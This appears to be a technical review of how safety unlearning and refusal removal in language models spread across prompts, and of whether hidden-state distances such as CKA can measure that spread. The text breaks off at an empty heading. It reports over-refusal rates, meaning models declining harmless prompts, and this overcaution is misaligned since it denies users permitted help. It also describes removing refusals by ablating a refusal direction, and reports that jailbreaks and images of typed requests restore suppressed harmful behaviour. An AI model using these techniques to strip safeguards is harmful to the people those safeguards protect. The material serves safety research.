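# Measuring how far safety unlearning and refusal removal spread across prompts, using a model's hidden states

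## What is removed, and what it means for the removal to spread

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train chat versions further so that they decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Researchers can later change this behaviour in two opposite ways. Unlearning is further training that should make a model lose specified content or stop producing it. Refusal removal makes a model stop declining requests, either through training or by editing its internal activations. Both methods use a limited set of examples, often a few hundred, but they also change how the model responds to other prompts. A model that has unlearned a hundred harmful answers will usually withhold others outside the training set, and a model that has lost its refusals on one subject may comply with requests on another.

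The spread of a removal to other prompts is usually called transfer. Testing for transfer by asking the model questions is slow because there are endless possible questions. Several groups have therefore looked for it in the vectors the model computes while it reads a prompt, but they disagree about what those vectors show.

### Prompts, tokens, layers and hidden states

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first adds information from the tokens before it, then adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. The hidden state is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write as $x_i^{(l)}$ in *Refusal in Language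 Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token of the answer.

A prompt has one hidden state for every token at every layer, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,600. To measure the distance between two prompts as a single number, researchers have to choose which hidden states to compare. They often choose those at the end of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole request only by that point. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, looked at the hidden states of the few formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the answer.

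### Two opposite operations

Unlearning requires two sets of text. The forget set holds the examples whose effect should be removed, and the retain set holds those on which the model's behavior should stay the same. In the original version of the problem, the forget set is part of the training data, and the ideal result is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set only (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*). In principle, forgetting should therefore spread to exactly those prompts where leaving the forget set out of training would have changed the model's behavior.

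Safety researchers use the vocabulary of unlearning, but nobody knows which training documents taught the model its harmful answers, so they can't compare their results with a model retrained without those documents. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the forget set consists of harmful prompts paired with harmful answers that a company wants its model to stop giving, and the retain set consists of ordinary inputs. The developer wants the effect to reach every harmful request and no harmless ones, but which requests count as harmful is a matter of policy.

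Refusal removal aims to stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in 13 open chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by erasing one component of the hidden states while the model ran. Others remove refusals by training, sometimes for a legitimate purpose. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant should perhaps decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) applied an unlearning method to a model's refusals on one subject, hoping to leave its refusals on other subjects intact. The same mathematics can thus serve either operation, but people who unlearn harmful answers hope the effect will spread to other harmful prompts, while those who remove refusals in one field do not want it to spread beyond that field.

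### Three training losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce a number called the loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the loss for most unlearning methods as a forget loss on the forget set $D_f$ plus a weighted retain loss on the retain set $D_r$. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, works on the model's output probabilities. Its forget loss is

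$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the response to forget, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio of the two probabilities, $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, starts at 1, and training pushes it towards zero. The strength of the push on each example is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the response becomes improbable. The older method, gradient ascent, keeps pushing at full strength on responses that are already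 improbable, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this soon damages the model so badly that it produces gibberish.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for making weapons. It works on hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x)-c\,u\right\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x)-h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x)\right\|_2^2 .$$

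$h_\theta^{(l)}(x)$ is the hidden state of text $x$ at a chosen layer $l$ in the model under training, averaged over tokens, and $h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x)$ is its equivalent in the frozen original model. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The vector $u$ has length one and a random direction, drawn once and then fixed; $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. Training moves the hidden states of harmful text towards $c\,u$ and keeps those of retained text close to their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this stops the model from answering correctly. If the hidden state of every token in a harmful text is $c\,u$ plus a little noise at layer $l$, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text was about. The model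 then becomes less confident in any next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, drops the random target. It asks only that the new hidden states on harmful text stand at right angles to the old ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}(\theta)=a_t\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\!\left(h_{\text{ref}}(x_f),\,h_\theta(x_f)\right)\right)+b_t\left\|h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\right\|_2 .$$

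The example $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the vectors are pushed apart only until they are at right angles. As the training step $t$ increases, the weight $a_t$ falls and $b_t$ rises.

NPO has no term for hidden states, so any change in them is a by-product of training and might be informative. RMU and circuit breaking, by contrast, directly train the hidden states to move or stay put. A representation distance is any number that measures how far apart two hidden states, or two sets of them, are. For RMU and circuit breaking, a large distance between the old and new model on the forget set, or a small one on the retain set, shows only that the training worked. The distance is informative about spread only on prompts in neither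 set.

Even there, the measured change depends on the layer. Zou and colleagues applied their loss at layers 10 and 20. On a harmful answer, the cosine between the old and new states changed sharply from layer 10 onwards and hardly at all at layer 5. The vectors also often grew much longer, though the forget loss did not require this.

### Measuring behaviour

Four quantities recur in this literature, and they come apart more often than one might expect.

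Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, which is normally another language model and makes some errors. Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful. They needed both because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful, such as the nonsense a model may give in response to a dangerous question after RMU. For the same reason, a fall in refusal rate after refusal removal is weaker evidence of danger than it looks until someone reads the answers.

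Over-refusal is an unwanted kind of transfer in which the model declines harmless prompts. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless prompts declined, usually using prompts that only sound dangerous. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods on 250 such prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal was 4.0% before unlearning, 5.2% after circuit breaking, 11.6% after RMU and 29.6% after a method built on NPO. The NPO-based method also trains the model on written refusals, which may account for some of the 29.6%. With a Mistral model of similar size, circuit breaking led to the highest over-refusal, at 10.0%, while RMU lowered it slightly, from 2.8% to 2.0%.

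The fourth measure needs no answer from the model at all. Take a fixed harmful response $y$ of $n$ tokens and compute how surprising the model finds it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. On harmful questions outside the training set, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured 1.71 for Llama before unlearning and about 589,000 after their NPO method. That is worse than blind guessing would do, as the model's vocabulary has only some 128,000 tokens.

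Ordinary training on refusals left the perplexity of the harmful text at 1.74. The model refused somewhat more often, but once it began the harmful text, the rest was as probable as before. Perplexity therefore captures something that refusal rates miss. However, part of the rise in perplexity came from harmless stock openings such as "Here's a plan", and the test covers only one wording of one answer.

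Some studies use multiple-choice accuracy instead. Fan and colleagues argue that this often overstates success because it doesn't measure what the model writes when it isn't given four options to choose from.

### The steps along which researchers test transfer

To measure transfer, a study needs target prompts that the removal was aimed at, related "near" prompts that it was not aimed at, and unrelated control prompts. "Near" can mean at least six different things.

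The smallest step away from a training prompt is a rewording of it. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes models that lose a fact in the form used for training but largely keep it in other forms. Its test material is about 200 famous people. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, and also when unrelated questions come first. Under this rule, measured knowledge rose by up to 43% in unlearned models. It also rose by 31% in the untouched model, because more attempts give more chances of a right answer, so only the excess over 31% counts against unlearning.

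A disguised request, or jailbreak, keeps the question but wraps it in something that hides its nature, such as a role-play. Unlearning works well against these disguises. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested hand-written disguises on the 100 questions used in training, and found that they succeeded 65.4% of the time against Llama without a defence, 56.0% after training on refusals and 0.1% after unlearning with the NPO method. Their explanation is that disguises change the question a great deal but the harmful answer very little, so a method that suppresses the answer does not need to recognise the question.

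The next step is spread to another topic of the same kind. The same experiment held back 100 further questions from the same benchmark, and the disguises' success rate on those fell from 67.8% to 0.8%. This is the most striking result for transfer in the unlearning literature, but the training and test questions came from one pool of 200 requests, so most kinds of harm probably appeared in training in some form. This step also includes spread to harmless neighbouring topics. Li, Pan and colleagues found that RMU preserved a model's knowledge of college biology but removed much of its knowledge of virology. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked Llama 100 benign questions close to the unlearned material and got useful answers to 97. The two results do not really conflict, because the first came from an exam and the second from judging free answers, and the studies used different methods and retain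 sets.

Spreading to another category of harm is a bigger step, and the evidence that it happens is mixed. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories and trained a model on each. Protection was strong within the training category, but how well it carried over to the others depended on which category that was. Broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than cybercrime.

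Mushtaq and colleagues did the opposite by removing refusals from a Mistral model. When they targeted cybersecurity, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity prompts and from 94% to 64% on general safety prompts. When they targeted general safety instead, its rate fell from 94% to about 37%, but cybersecurity lost a larger share of its refusals, falling from 67% to 10%. The refusal rate on toxicity prompts barely changed. Such comparisons also depend on the starting rates. The model refused only 28% of privacy prompts to begin with, so that rate had little room to fall.

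Studies disagree on how far unlearning spreads across languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that it stays mostly in the training language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also links transfer to shared script and language family, and finds that it is stronger in one direction than in the other. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that forgetting does spread across languages, though how much depends heavily on the training language, and that damage to material the model should keep can spread more easily than the forgetting. In one setting, after NPO training in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 on such material in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in other languages. If we checked only whether answers in other languages had disappeared, this damage would look like excellent transfer.

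Last, removal can spread from one medium to another. Balaji and colleagues unlearned harmful content in models that accept both text and images. In one model, unlearning from text left an attack success rate of 0.4% on harmful images, whereas unlearning from images left 13.9% on text. When they showed the models images of the forbidden requests written out in words, as much as 58 to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back.

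That last result makes it harder to order the steps by distance. A picture of a typed sentence seems closer to the sentence than a photograph does, yet the removal spread to the photograph and not to the picture of the sentence. Human intuition is a poor guide to which prompts are close, but hidden states might show which ones the model treats as similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that harmless prompts were refused more often when their hidden states were close to those of phrases the model had learned to refuse.

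*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction in the hidden states for each, but pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect on its behaviour, increasing both refusals and over-refusal. This gives reason to doubt that the distance between hidden states can measure how far a removal spreads, though views differ on how to interpret the result.

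## How distances between hidden states are computed

Researchers compute distances between hidden states for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Let $h_M(p)$ be the hidden state of prompt $p$ in model $M$, and let $d$ be a distance. To predict whether a removal aimed at one prompt may also affect another, researchers compare the two prompts in the unedited model, using $d(h_{\text{old}}(p),h_{\text{old}}(q))$. To measure how much an edit changed the hidden state of a single prompt, they compare that prompt in the unedited and edited models, using $d(h_{\text{old}}(p),h_{\text{new}}(p))$, which can be computed only after the edit.

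*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* makes two kinds of comparison. It compares an English question with its Russian translation within one model to see whether the model treats them alike, and it compares the same question before and after unlearning to see what changed. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions. If an edit shifts every hidden state in the same direction by the same amount, the distances between prompts stay the same even though every hidden state has moved.

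We will use one small example for all the formulas below. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates instead of thousands, and three prompts have the states $A=(4,1)$, $B=(4,2)$ and $C=(1,4)$. The model refuses a prompt when the first coordinate of its state exceeds 2, so it refuses A and B and answers C. The second coordinate represents something unrelated to refusal, such as prompt length. In a real model nobody knows the rule in advance, but here we can check each distance against it.

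### Layer, token and pooling

The choice of layer can determine the result. When *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compared models before and after unlearning, the hidden states stayed very similar through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply in the rest. It's safer to report the distance at every layer, because a researcher who looked at only one could conclude that unlearning had done almost nothing or a lot, depending on the layer.

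Distances are usually computed at the last token of the prompt, but the model also prepares the first word of its answer at that position. In the multilingual experiments, an English question and its translation had similar hidden states until the late layers, where the similarity fell sharply. Much of that drop disappeared when the model was instructed to answer in English regardless of the question's language. Late-layer distances therefore partly reflect the language of the coming answer rather than differences in how the model represents the question's meaning.

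Pooling, which usually means averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, avoids dependence on one position but dilutes local changes. If an edit moves the last token's hidden state by 10 units in a 50-token prompt and leaves the others unchanged, the average moves by only 0.2 units. Papers aren't always clear about whether their hidden states are pooled or taken from the final token. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* describes them as pooled in one place and as those of the final token in another.

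### Distances between two vectors

The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(u,v)=\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j (u_j-v_j)^2}.$$

In the example, A and B are 1 apart, and A and C are $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.24$ apart. This looks sensible as a forecast, since the two refused prompts, A and B, are closer together. Distance is misleading for a fourth prompt, $D=(4,9)$, which the model refuses for exactly the same reason as A. Any edit that stops the model refusing A by lowering A's first coordinate to 2 or less will do the same for D if it lowers D's by as much. Yet D is 8 units from A, almost twice as far as C, which the model never refused.

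Euclidean distance gives every coordinate equal weight, whether or not the model later uses it for refusing. In practice, a few directions dominate the distance. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that Euclidean distances depend mainly on the directions in which the hidden states vary most. If refusal depends on a direction with little variation, that direction will barely affect the distance.

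Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity is $18/(\sqrt{17}\sqrt{20})\approx 0.98$ for A and B, and $8/17\approx 0.47$ for A and C. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't detect the lengthening of vectors that Zou and colleagues saw after circuit breaking. Some researchers scale every vector to length one and then take Euclidean distances, as *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* does for part of its analysis. These distances give the same information as cosine similarity, because $\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$ for vectors of length one.

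Cosine also depends heavily on where the origin is. Adding $(20,20)$ to every point in the example leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged but raises the cosine of A and C from 0.47 to $1008/1017\approx 0.99$. Hidden states in real language models similarly share a large common component. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found high cosines even between unrelated questions, and therefore interpreted only differences between layers and between models. A cosine of 0.9 means very little without the cosine between unrelated prompts for comparison.

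The standard remedy is centring, which subtracts the average hidden state of the whole set from each member. The average of A, B and C is $(3,\tfrac73)$. After subtraction, the cosine of A and B is 0.82 and that of A and C is −0.97, so the contrast between the pairs is much clearer. However, the cosine of two prompts now also depends on the other prompts in the set. If we add ten more prompts, the average moves and the cosine of A and C changes, even though their original hidden states stay the same.

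Centring, which subtracts the average hidden state, mostly helps when forecasting how an edit will spread across prompts, because a component common to all prompts can't distinguish between them. But it can seriously distort a measurement of what the edit changed. If a researcher subtracts each model's own average from its states, the comparison loses any shift the edit caused equally in all prompts. Subtracting the old model's average from both sets would preserve that shift.

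### Group averages, directions and ablation

Many studies compare sets of prompts rather than single ones. The simplest measure is the distance between the two averages, or centroids:

$$d(S,T)=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|_2,\qquad \mu_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h\in S}h .$$

The refused prompts in the example average $(4,1.5)$ and the answered one is at $(1,4)$, so the distance is about 3.91. This measure does not account for how widely each group spreads around its average. An edit that moved A up by 3 and B down by 3 would leave the average unchanged.

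For a record of change, the fix is to use both kinds of distance. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* splits the change in each prompt $i$ into a part common to all prompts and a remainder of its own:

$$\Delta_i=h_{\text{new}}(i)-h_{\text{old}}(i)=g+\varepsilon_i .$$

If $g$ is the average change, the remainders $\varepsilon_i$ average zero, and the mean squared change equals $\|g\|^2$ plus the mean of $\|\varepsilon_i\|^2$. The distance between centroids depends only on $g$, while the average distance between old and new versions of each prompt depends on both $g$ and the remainders. In most of the languages tested, the centroid distance stayed about the same at every layer while the average distance per prompt grew towards the output, so the common shift was stable and the changes specific to each prompt built up in the later layers. The exception was Chinese, where the centroid distance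 spiked at around layers 8 to 18.

A projection discards everything except movement along one chosen direction. For a direction $\hat r$ of length one, the projection of $h$ is the single number $\hat r\cdot h$, and whatever happens at right angles to $\hat r$ doesn't affect it. For refusals, the usual choice is the refusal direction, the average state on prompts the model should refuse minus the average on those it should answer. Ablation removes the component along that direction:

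$$r=\mu_{\text{refuse}}-\mu_{\text{answer}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|_2},\qquad h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r .$$

*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same operation to make an image classifier forget one class of pictures. The paper writes the operation as the matrix $P=I-ww^{\top}/\|w\|^2$, where $w$ comes from the classifier's weights for that class or, if these aren't available, from the average hidden state of the class's pictures.

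Ablation fails in this example because of the prompts used to find the refusal direction. Refusal depends only on the first coordinate, but the refused and answered prompts also differ in the second, so the computed direction is $(4,1.5)-(1,4)=(3,-2.5)$. Ablating along it sends A to $(2.13,2.56)$, B to $(2.62,3.15)$ and C to $(2.38,2.85)$. All three first coordinates exceed 2, so the model still refuses A and B and now refuses C as well. If the answered prompt had been $(1,1.5)$, the difference would have been $(3,0)$ and the ablation would have worked. The two groups of prompts should therefore differ in whether the model refuses them and in as little else as possible. From here on, "the ablation" means removing the first coordinate.

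### Centred kernel alignment

The measures so far only work if each coordinate means the same thing in both vectors. This isn't the case for two networks trained separately, because nothing makes the 100th coordinate of one correspond to the 100th of the other. Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare such networks. Within each network, CKA computes the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of examples, which gives a table of how similar that network makes them. It then compares the two tables.

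Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ prompts and one column for each of $p$ coordinates in one model, and let $Y$ be the same for the other model. Subtract each column's average from it. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products of matching entries in the two tables of similarities, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it. It runs from 0 to 1.

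CKA stays the same when all the hidden states are rotated together, multiplied by the same number, or shifted by the same vector. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the last of these a translation. Translation has no effect because the formula starts by subtracting each column's average, which removes any constant added to that column.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, ignores still more differences between sets. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that it treats two sets as equivalent whenever some reversible linear transformation maps one onto the other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property is useless when there are at least as many coordinates as examples, because it gives the same score to every set of full rank, meaning one in which no example is a weighted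 sum of the others. This applies to a study with 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates. Some versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, so that near neighbours can count for more than distant ones, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from these and the dot-product version in most experiments.

Comparisons before and after unlearning may not need CKA. The edited model starts from the original's parameters, so the coordinates of their hidden states already correspond, at least roughly. CKA ignores rotations and shifts, which is necessary for comparing independently trained models but may hide the change being measured between a model and its edited copy. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* uses cosine instead because CKA compares the structure of two whole sets and doesn't show which questions' hidden states moved.

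CKA also has a problem with small samples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random numbers when coordinates greatly outnumber examples. They cite an approximation for its expected value which, when both sets have $p$ coordinates, reduces to

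$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, this is $4096/4197\approx 0.976$. A researcher could compare a model with pure noise and report near-perfect agreement.

Much of the inflation comes from the diagonal of each table, where each example is compared with itself. Debiased CKA corrects for this. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean no more agreement than chance. Balaji and colleagues used it to compare models before and after unlearning, with 100 examples each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. Like ordinary CKA, it ignores a shift shared by all examples, because centring removes that shift. The debiased version also needs at least four examples, so the calculations below use the ordinary formula.

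### Four edits to the example

Subtracting the averages turns the three prompts into

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac43\\[2pt]1&-\tfrac13\\[2pt]-2&\tfrac53\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}6&-5\\[2pt]-5&\tfrac{14}{3}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|X^{\top}X\|_F\approx 10.38 .$$

Ablate the first coordinate, and the prompts become $(0,1)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,4)$. No first coordinate exceeds 2, so the model refuses nothing. Only the second column of $X$ survives in $Y$, which gives

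$$\text{CKA}=\frac{(-5)^2+(\tfrac{14}{3})^2}{10.38\times\tfrac{14}{3}}\approx\frac{46.8}{48.4}\approx 0.97 .$$

The edit has eliminated refusal, yet the score is close to its maximum because the two coordinates are strongly negatively correlated across these prompts (−0.94). After the ablation, the second coordinate still keeps A and B together and C apart, so the table of similarities has much the same pattern as before. Something similar probably happens with real prompts, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and wording, and those differences remain after the refusal component is removed.

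A different edit, made without the ablation, subtracts 2.5 from the first coordinate of each original prompt. The prompts become $(1.5,1)$, $(1.5,2)$ and $(-1.5,4)$, and the model again refuses nothing. The first column's average also falls by 2.5, so the centred matrix is still $X$ and CKA is exactly 1. In the decomposition into $g$ and $\varepsilon_i$, centring cancels the common part $g$, so the new centred states equal the old ones plus the remainders $\varepsilon_i$. If an edit consists only of a common shift, the remainders are zero and CKA is 1, however large the shift is and whatever it does to behaviour.

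A CKA of 1.0 means that the arrangement of the prompts relative to one another is unchanged, up to a rotation and a change of scale. Balaji and colleagues state that it means the representations themselves are unchanged, which is too strong. The difference matters a great deal for refusals, because one of the simplest ways to change refusals is to shift the hidden states of all prompts in the same direction, and CKA does not detect such a shift.

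The third edit adds 6 to the second coordinate of each original prompt, giving $(4,7)$, $(4,8)$ and $(1,10)$. Every point moves 6 units, further than any point moved in the ablation or the 2.5 shift, but the model still refuses A and B and answers C. CKA is exactly 1, which matches the unchanged behaviour. It was also exactly 1 for the 2.5 shift, which ended all refusals, so the score doesn't distinguish the two shifts.

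CKA can also fail in the opposite way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when an edit moves only some of the points. As the distance they move goes to infinity, linear CKA between the old and new sets approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of points that do not move, $\rho$ is their share of the total, and $\bar x_S$ is their average in the centred data. The second denominator is the average squared length of all the points, and $D$ measures how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. In the example, if B alone moves ever further along the second coordinate, the formula gives $2\times(0.278/3.56)\times 1.03\approx 0.16$. Adding only 10 to B's second coordinate lowers CKA to 0.13, though the model still refuses A and B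 exactly as before. In a set of thousands of prompts, one stray point can reduce CKA almost to zero.

The four edits compare as follows. Distances and cosines are between the old and new state of each prompt, averaged over the three prompts.

| Edit | Average distance moved | Average cosine | CKA | Average change in first coordinate | Refusals left, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate first coordinate | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.97 | −3.0 | 0 |
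| Subtract 2.5 from first coordinate | 2.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Add 6 to second coordinate | 6.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Add 10 to second coordinate of B only | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0 | 2 |

CKA shows a large change only for an edit that had no effect on refusals. Euclidean distance ranks subtracting 2.5 from the first coordinate as the smallest edit, though it ended both refusals. Cosine does somewhat better and singles out the ablation, but it rates adding 6 to the second coordinate as a bigger change than subtracting 2.5 from the first.

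Only the projection on the first coordinate gets all four right. We could choose that coordinate because we made up the rule. The projection still doesn't show where the threshold is. If the shift had been 1.5 instead of 2.5, the first coordinates of A and B would have fallen to 2.5 and the model would still have refused both. To tell what a change does, one needs to know its direction and how close the prompt was to the boundary, as well as its size.

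The example is contrived, and real edits may well move hidden states in ways that distances track better. But Klabunde and colleagues also conclude that measures of representation and measures of behaviour can't generally be expected to correlate. They add that if two models behave differently on the same inputs, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final output step accounts for the difference. So if a prompt's hidden states are exactly the same in the old and new models, and the output step hasn't changed, both models will treat the prompt the same way. A distance of zero shows that the states are identical only if the measure ignores no differences, which rules out cosine and CKA. A small distance doesn't give the same guarantee, because in the example a prompt with a first coordinate of 2.01 needs to move by only 0.01 for the model to stop refusing it.

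On real data, CKA can also miss important changes because high-variance directions dominate the score. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that removed low-variance directions from hidden states. The removal barely changed CKA, but classifiers trained to extract information from those states lost a significant amount of accuracy. If a model represents refusal in a low-variance direction, an edit could remove refusal with almost no effect on the score.

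### Composite scores

Some researchers combine several distances in one number. The Representation Unlearning Score, from Le and colleagues, rewards change on the forget set and stability on the retain set. With the original model as the reference, it is

$$\text{RUS}=\frac{2\,(1-\text{CKA}_f)\,\text{CKA}_r}{(1-\text{CKA}_f)+\text{CKA}_r},$$

where $\text{CKA}_f$ compares the original and unlearned models on the forget set and $\text{CKA}_r$ compares them on the retain set. This is a harmonic mean, so a method scores well only if it does well on both counts. A second version takes a model retrained without the forget set as its reference. High CKA on the forget set is then good, and $\text{CKA}_f$ replaces $1-\text{CKA}_f$ in the formula.

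The score comes from work on image classifiers, which Le and colleagues tested on small photographs and microscope images of tissue. In that work, forgetting means losing one class of images, and the theory relies on the tendency of classes in well-trained classifiers to cluster around evenly spaced centres. Refusals in a chat model may not be arranged this way.

The score also misses any change that doesn't affect CKA. If an edit shifts every forget-set prompt by the same vector, $\text{CKA}_f$ is 1 and the first version of the score is 0, its worst possible value, even if the model's behaviour on those prompts has completely changed. An ablation that leaves $\text{CKA}_f$ at 0.97, with perfect stability on the retain set, would score $2\times0.03/1.03\approx 0.06$.

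Le and colleagues define success more strictly, as making the distribution of hidden states close to that of the retrained model. They suggest measures such as the Wasserstein-2 distance, which reflects how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If every hidden state shifted by the same vector, this distance would equal the vector's length. They chose CKA instead because two separate training runs may produce hidden states that differ by a rotation or a change of scale. This is a good reason when the reference is a retrained model, but a much weaker one when it is the original. They also prove that as hidden states converge in Euclidean distance, their CKA converges too. The converse is false, because adding 6 to every second coordinate of each hidden state changes the Euclidean distance but not the CKA.

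### Distances from a separate model

All the distances above come from the model under study. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) instead use a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector meant to represent its subject. To study how unlearning dangerous biology affects knowledge of neighbouring subjects, they ran every article in the English Wikipedia through this model. They base the distance between two topics on the cosine between their articles' vectors. Distance can also be measured by rank, where the nearest article to a topic gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on up to 1,000.

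Under their definition, distance needn't satisfy the triangle inequality, and the distance from one topic to another needn't equal the distance back. Rank, in particular, is not symmetric, since a topic's nearest neighbour may have many nearer neighbours of its own. Rank also depends on how many other topics are nearby, so a topic's fifth-nearest neighbour may be closely related to it or unrelated. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest article is on the weaponisation of anthrax and the seventh is on a data leak at a genetic testing company. For Agent Orange, the herbicide, the nearest is on an album of the same name and the sixth is "Blood orange".

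Editing a model doesn't change distances computed with a separate embedding model, even when the method trains hidden states directly, as RMU and circuit breaking do. Researchers can also use the same distances for any number of models. But these distances don't measure how the model under study groups its prompts. A question about the history of a poison and a request for help making it are close in subject, yet a chat model may answer one and refuse the other. If a removal spreads in a pattern specific to the edited model, only that model's own hidden states could predict it.

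## The view that removal spreads to prompts whose representations are close

A removal changes parameters the model uses for every prompt. If two prompts have nearly the same hidden states at some layer, the later layers receive nearly the same input for both, so a change in those layers that alters the answer to one will probably alter the answer to the other. On this reasoning, a removal spreads from its target prompts to whichever prompts lie close to them in the unedited model. A developer could then predict roughly where the effect will spread by measuring these distances before training. However, the argument is certain to hold only for identical hidden states, and experiments are needed to determine how well it applies to similar ones.

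An early version of the idea comes from work on image classifiers. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) scored how entangled a forget set and a retain set were in the original model, using each set's average hidden state and the average over all the training data. Every unlearning algorithm in the comparison did worse when the two sets were more entangled. The suggested reason is that forcing a wrong label on a picture in the forget set tends to give the same wrong label to any picture in the retain set with almost the same hidden state. This spread damages a classifier, but it could be very useful to a developer who wants a chat model to withhold harmful answers that nobody has listed.

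### A hundred questions for training and a hundred for testing

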